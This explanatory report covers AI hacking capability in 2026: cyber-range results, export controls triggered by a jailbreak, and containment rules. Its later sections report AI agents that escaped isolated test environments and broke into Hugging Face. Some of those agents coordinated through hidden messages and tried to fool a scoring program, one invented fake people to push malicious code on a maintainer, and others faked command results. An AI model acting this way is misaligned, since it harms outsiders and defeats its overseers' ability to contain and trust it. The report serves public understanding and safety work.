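Sceptics can point to the convenient timing of some companies' statements about AI hacking risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating on launch day, although the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several of these companies sell defences against such attacks.

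Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, which organises outside hackers to test software, made a related complaint in CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*. He said that "the bottleneck was never the AI model" and that competition over access did nothing about the bigger problem of managing vulnerabilities once people find them. Ford sells a rival service, but the slow patching in hospitals and small firms suggests he is right about the bottleneck.

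The charge is much weaker if it means that the results are false. Google confirmed and fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and AISI, which sells no models, measured the same steep rise in hacking skill as the developers. OpenAI also published the tests on which its new cyber model did worse than the general one, even though those results don't help advertise it.

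Withheld releases are weak evidence against the charge that AI companies measure hacking skill to help sell security tools, though they are the usual reply to it. Anthropic lost sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but the restriction also led companies to lobby for access. OpenAI's motives in August are just as unclear. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability and within days launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted customers. A company interested only in sales would have been reluctant to hold back its best model. But the delay also gave security teams reason to think that attackers might soon have something better, just as OpenAI had a new defensive product to offer.

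## Cyber results decide who gets a model, 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of how well it could hack. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, quotes the company's warning that the fallout for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business took part.

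The partners had the model for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to everyone. The government banned foreign users three days later.

### The Last Ones

The strongest independent evidence about Mythos Preview came from AISI's cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The model starts inside the network, where the designers planted a route for it to find. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

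AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. Epoch AI identifies this as the version that Glasswing's partners used.

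Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The older checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

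As in most cyber ranges, nobody was defending either network, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Cyber time horizons

In the spring of 2026 AISI had only those two ranges, which was too few to measure a trend. It used its larger collection of short hacking tasks instead and calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. The method has four steps:

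1. AISI gives each task a human time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. The model attempts the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period.

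Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. These rates mean growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the faster figure. Leaving out a single model moved the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for programming, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the fast growth was probably not specific to AISI's tasks.

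The method needs tasks that a model sometimes fails, and AISI had almost run out of long ones for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate a horizon for such models.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about five doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that increase would have taken nearly two years, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, since other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and six tasks are a small sample. AISI did not claim to know whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

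### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The lead maintainer of curl, the data-transfer program, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

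Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June and treated exploit-writing and vulnerability discovery separately, which resolves much of the disagreement.

The sceptics were mostly wrong about exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some evaluators had tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the gap.

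The evidence on vulnerability discovery is much less clear, because no benchmark left enough room for higher scores. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. The new model may not account for the whole increase, because Glasswing also paid for far more searching than anyone had done before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

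The curl project was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at discovery. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case no model could have done much better.

Epoch thought the practical gain in discovery came from sorting real flaws from false ones. A model that can write an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, so people waste less time on bad reports. Curl's maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were, even though four of the five reports were wrong. AISLE's result is weaker than it sounds, since recognising a flaw someone has already found may be easier than finding it in a large program. The calm after GPT-5.5's release is also weak evidence, because attackers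 take time to adopt new tools.

Anthropic's claim of a leap therefore seems justified for writing exploits but unproven for finding vulnerabilities. An attacker needs to do both, but if vulnerabilities were already easy to find, better exploit-writing would remove the main remaining obstacle.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes cyber capability the only criterion for whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Biden's 2023 order had listed hacking alongside weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

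The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention a model's size or the computation used to train it, so a small model built for hacking could qualify, even though Biden's interim rule would not have covered it. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

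The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before even a limited release such as Glasswing. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

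The government also wants defenders to have the covered models. Another section of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organizations are slow to patch, so they may need the help more than Glasswing's partners did.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the benchmarking section as the most consequential part for developers. Developers can decline to join the scheme, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The NSA would presumably need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so the inability to opt out applies mostly to models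 that are already available.

Critics also objected to the secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to evaluate the most powerful models and who finds out what they conclude. There is a reasonable case for classifying the tasks, because publishing them would help developers train for the test and might reveal what the NSA knows about attacks. The case for classifying the threshold is weaker, because companies need to know it to plan a release.

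The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 9 July, identified further gaps in the order, which leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money. It warned that models could escape review if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. The benchmarks and the voluntary scheme were due on 1 August. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the NSA had finished them on time or whether they were any good.

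### The export-control letter of 12 June

The administration barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for the benchmarks. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, Anthropic would need a licence for any foreign user, including its own foreign employees.

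Anthropic also cut off Americans, though the letter did not tell it to. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

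The directive followed a warning from Amazon. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on the Thursday. Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a way around all the safeguards. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then.

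Semafor also reported a suspicion within the government that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but couldn't establish what evidence there was for this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

So the immediate cause was a failure of safeguards, not a high score on a hacking test. But Albergotti points out that people had found jailbreaks for every earlier model too, and the government had not restricted those. An official explained that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's capability and so did not pose the same risk. This model's hacking ability seems to be why the government would not tolerate a common kind of failure.

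That explanation doesn't account for the form of the ban. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, and a foreign engineer at a security company is no more likely than an American colleague to misuse the model. Export controls probably appealed to officials because they already had the legal power to impose them, and the controls could take effect within hours.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused contract terms that would have allowed "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic specifically or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish".

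The controls also affected users in allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can unplug it.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Officials gave two different conditions for lifting the controls, and Anthropic could act on only the first. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

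Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic switch Mythos 5 back on for selected American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick, in a letter that day, praised "significant progress" in the talks and said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department removed the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July, with added safeguards meant to address the government's concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

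Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order had disclaimed any requirement for such approval. The two are legally compatible, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models and the Commerce Department was using export-control law. The difference may not matter much to a developer planning a release, since an official had already told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first.

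Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* complained that this approval had no set process. That seems right, since Anthropic had been giving the government's testing centre, CAISI, access to its models before release, and this did not protect the company.

### Zero Energy

AISI had promised harder ranges after testing Mythos Preview. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research departments each have a separate system for managing Windows accounts. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic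 and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a way in. It gave each model a Linux machine connected to the network, no login details and a single goal, which was to recover the password hash of the research department's main administrator account. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password.)

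AISI published the results on 1 December. The medians are for successful runs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs but might still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The gap between these results and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only in July, is still far too large to be luck. However, AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

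Its fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and nobody has measured how long human attackers would need.

How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly. They formed hypotheses about the network's protections, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Four weeks earlier, according to Martin, the head of the NCSC had said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". That was a fair description of real attacks at the time, but it may soon stop being accurate.

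AISI's conditions were generous to the models in several ways:

- It disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- Automated security software was running, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.
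- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

The third of these matters most, because AISI had meant to test whether a model could break in and then take over, but the models in effect started with a foothold. The next version of the range will test the two situations separately. The lack of defenders matters too, because a security team would have a long time to notice a 15-hour attack.

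The network may also have been harder to attack because it had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which give attackers openings. AISI didn't test what a skilled person could achieve with the model's help, and it describes the results as a minimum.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, and the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides similar evidence, reporting that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile systems. The misconfigured range can't explain that result, because Irregular's findings were in real products.

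*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released it within days, with tighter safeguards for everyone except vetted users. In April, Anthropic had withheld from the public a model that finished a much easier range in six of ten attempts. A high cyber score no longer meant that a developer would withhold a model altogether, but much now depended on whether the safeguards held.

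### The NCSC's response and the lead over open models

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised them to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's warning that AISI's results are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. That phrase doesn't fit the fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use, so readers can't turn it into a probability. The NCSC also expected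 that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September a senior NCSC official had warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Restricting access works only while nobody else has an equally capable model. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model might match it between January and March 2027. The NCSC said only that comparable ability would probably reach open models during 2027. Once it does, neither vetting customers nor a letter from the Commerce Department will keep that level of skill from criminals. An organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems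 would already need to have started.

Governments can still measure models they don't control. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The security experts who opposed the June ban had named an earlier Kimi model as one that could already do what worried officials about Fable 5. The institutes compared K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a description of a flaw and gets credit for each step towards running its own code, so the benchmark measures the ability to write exploits, not to find flaws.

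In June, Epoch AI had listed ExploitBench among the new tests that could still separate the best models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench three months later. The benchmark can no longer rank the strongest models but is still useful for measuring how quickly the others are catching up.

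## Cyber tests that reached real systems, July to December 2026

AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests for about two months in the summer of 2026 because agents under test had attacked real people who had no part in the tests. Two weeks before those attacks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which also had no part in the testing, during a test of their hacking skill.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

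OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that agents got onto the public internet starting on 8 July. They found Hugging Face users' login details already exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and copied four private code repositories, some credentials and some internal data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

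An internal OpenAI research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and never meant to release it.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack and acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

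Many of these agents had been attempting impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the hacking. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the program. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their generated flags, without attacking anyone.

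OpenAI had several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May, and in late June agents in an ExploitGym run took over a shared internal service. An alert on 27 June led staff to that run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

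Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been broken into. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in only on 20 July, while investigating agents that had attacked its own research systems. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

The independent investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Around 7% of those transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked, though only in small trials. The headline figures are therefore approximate.

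### Attacks on real people during an AISI test

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 looks much more prone to this, but the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

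In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

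AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some of its prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But poor test design explains only part of what happened, because some agents targeted outsiders even when they had all the instructions they needed.

A model might also have thought that everyone it met was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Anthropic didn't excuse the model either. Its own assessment found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World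 Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

### Tests left online by mistake

Other agents reached real systems because of simple errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

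On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case, a break-in, had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so testers who haven't searched their old records can't be sure they have had no break-ins.

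OpenAI disclosed a similar error in tests run by Irregular. The made-up name of a practice target matched the address of a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

| Test | How agents reached real systems | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | They broke out of an environment meant to isolate them | Intrusion into Hugging Face; theft of private code and credentials |
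| AISI's ranges | AISI had allowed internet access | None, though agents targeted real people |
| An outside partner's tests of Claude | A configuration error | Unauthorised access in four cases |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | A configuration error and a shared name | A break-in at one website, with no wider impact found |

### Why hacking tests carry this risk

In a hacking test, the model acts on computers, while a question-based test produces only text. If a model correctly answers a question about a pathogen, somebody would still have to make the pathogen. In a hacking test, the evaluators ask the model to attack, give it the tools and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. If they also connect it to the internet for realism, it can use the same commands on a practice server and on a stranger's. Cheating is also more dangerous in a hacking test because the model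 may break into a real system, whereas cheating on a quiz only spoils the score. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

The risk grows with the skill being tested, as OpenAI had warned in 2025. It also grows with the number of agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If only one agent in 10,000 would try to break out, a batch of 20,000 would still include at least one such agent about 86% of the time. At OpenAI, the first agents to find a way out could tell the others.

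Testing for maximum ability increases the risk that agents will attack systems outside their task. OpenAI ran the July tests without the instructions and software it uses in its products. In early experiments after the break-in, it found that these could make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

### New limits on testing

AISI resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, after working on security with the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes:

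- **Internet access.** Evaluators must now justify it, where they used to grant it by default in cyber tests, and finer controls limit what agents can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** New systems watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, AISI's general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after the attacks had begun.
- **Task design.** AISI checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and plans for the possibility that an agent will ignore the limits.

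AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whatever the model does. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and advises them to practise emergency shutdowns. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

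OpenAI switched ExploitGym off and removed the shared service from its research environment. It planned more monitoring of models' written reasoning and several independent layers of protection, so that one unknown flaw could no longer let an agent out. In September another research model still gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access.

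OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped in July only if someone had given the order. In June, staff had seen a warning but let the test continue.

These limits make tests less realistic. A criminal can download a new tool, look up a flaw published that morning or rent a server, but an agent confined to approved sites or a stored copy of the web may be unable to do any of these. A model that fails such a test might succeed without these limits. Passing is still informative, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest range in November, after the new controls were in place, so the controls didn't hide its hacking ability.

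### Lawsuits and investigations

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill cites the incident and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has attributed the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is harder to argue because, by OpenAI's own chronology, agents had escaped their limits in May and June, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

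The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Since August it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

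But the Commission may not have authority over these tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale, which supports their view. If they are right, the Act applies least to a model when its safeguards are off and it is most likely to attack someone.

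### More testing or narrower testing

The Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although some commentators suspected that the incidents were meant to show off the developers' new models, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The victim reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI's account of ignored warnings now helps the state that is suing it. AISI, which has no models to sell, also had to admit mistakes.

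The incidents are better evidence of hacking ability than any practice exercise, because Hugging Face's systems were real and nobody had planted flaws in them. They also show that developers can be victims, since agents took control of some of OpenAI's research machines. Both points strengthen the case for measuring hacking ability, as governments were already preparing to do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its testing scheme in early August, weeks after the breaches, but Trump had ordered it in June.

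The case for narrower tests is also strong, because outsiders bear a risk they didn't agree to. Evaluators can often measure exploit-writing without an open network, and they learn little from letting thousands of agents work on unsolvable tasks. AISI has a further reason to be careful because it can't compel companies to share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Another serious incident could lead companies to withdraw the access it depends on.

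Giving up cyber tests would not remove the danger, though. One of the first agents to attack OpenAI's shared service did so on 8 May, during ordinary training, after being asked to complete a spreadsheet. It couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through to the internet. A developer that had never tested its models for hacking could have the same problem and know less about it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

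Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security won't by itself prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Developers also need to know whether a model will stay within its task, and tests of this have given different results. GPT-6 Astra left the tempting targets alone in OpenAI's test, but AISI found in September that the model made unauthorised attacks on software projects in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The results may both be correct, since the situations differed, so a developer can't safely relax containment on the basis of good behaviour in one test.
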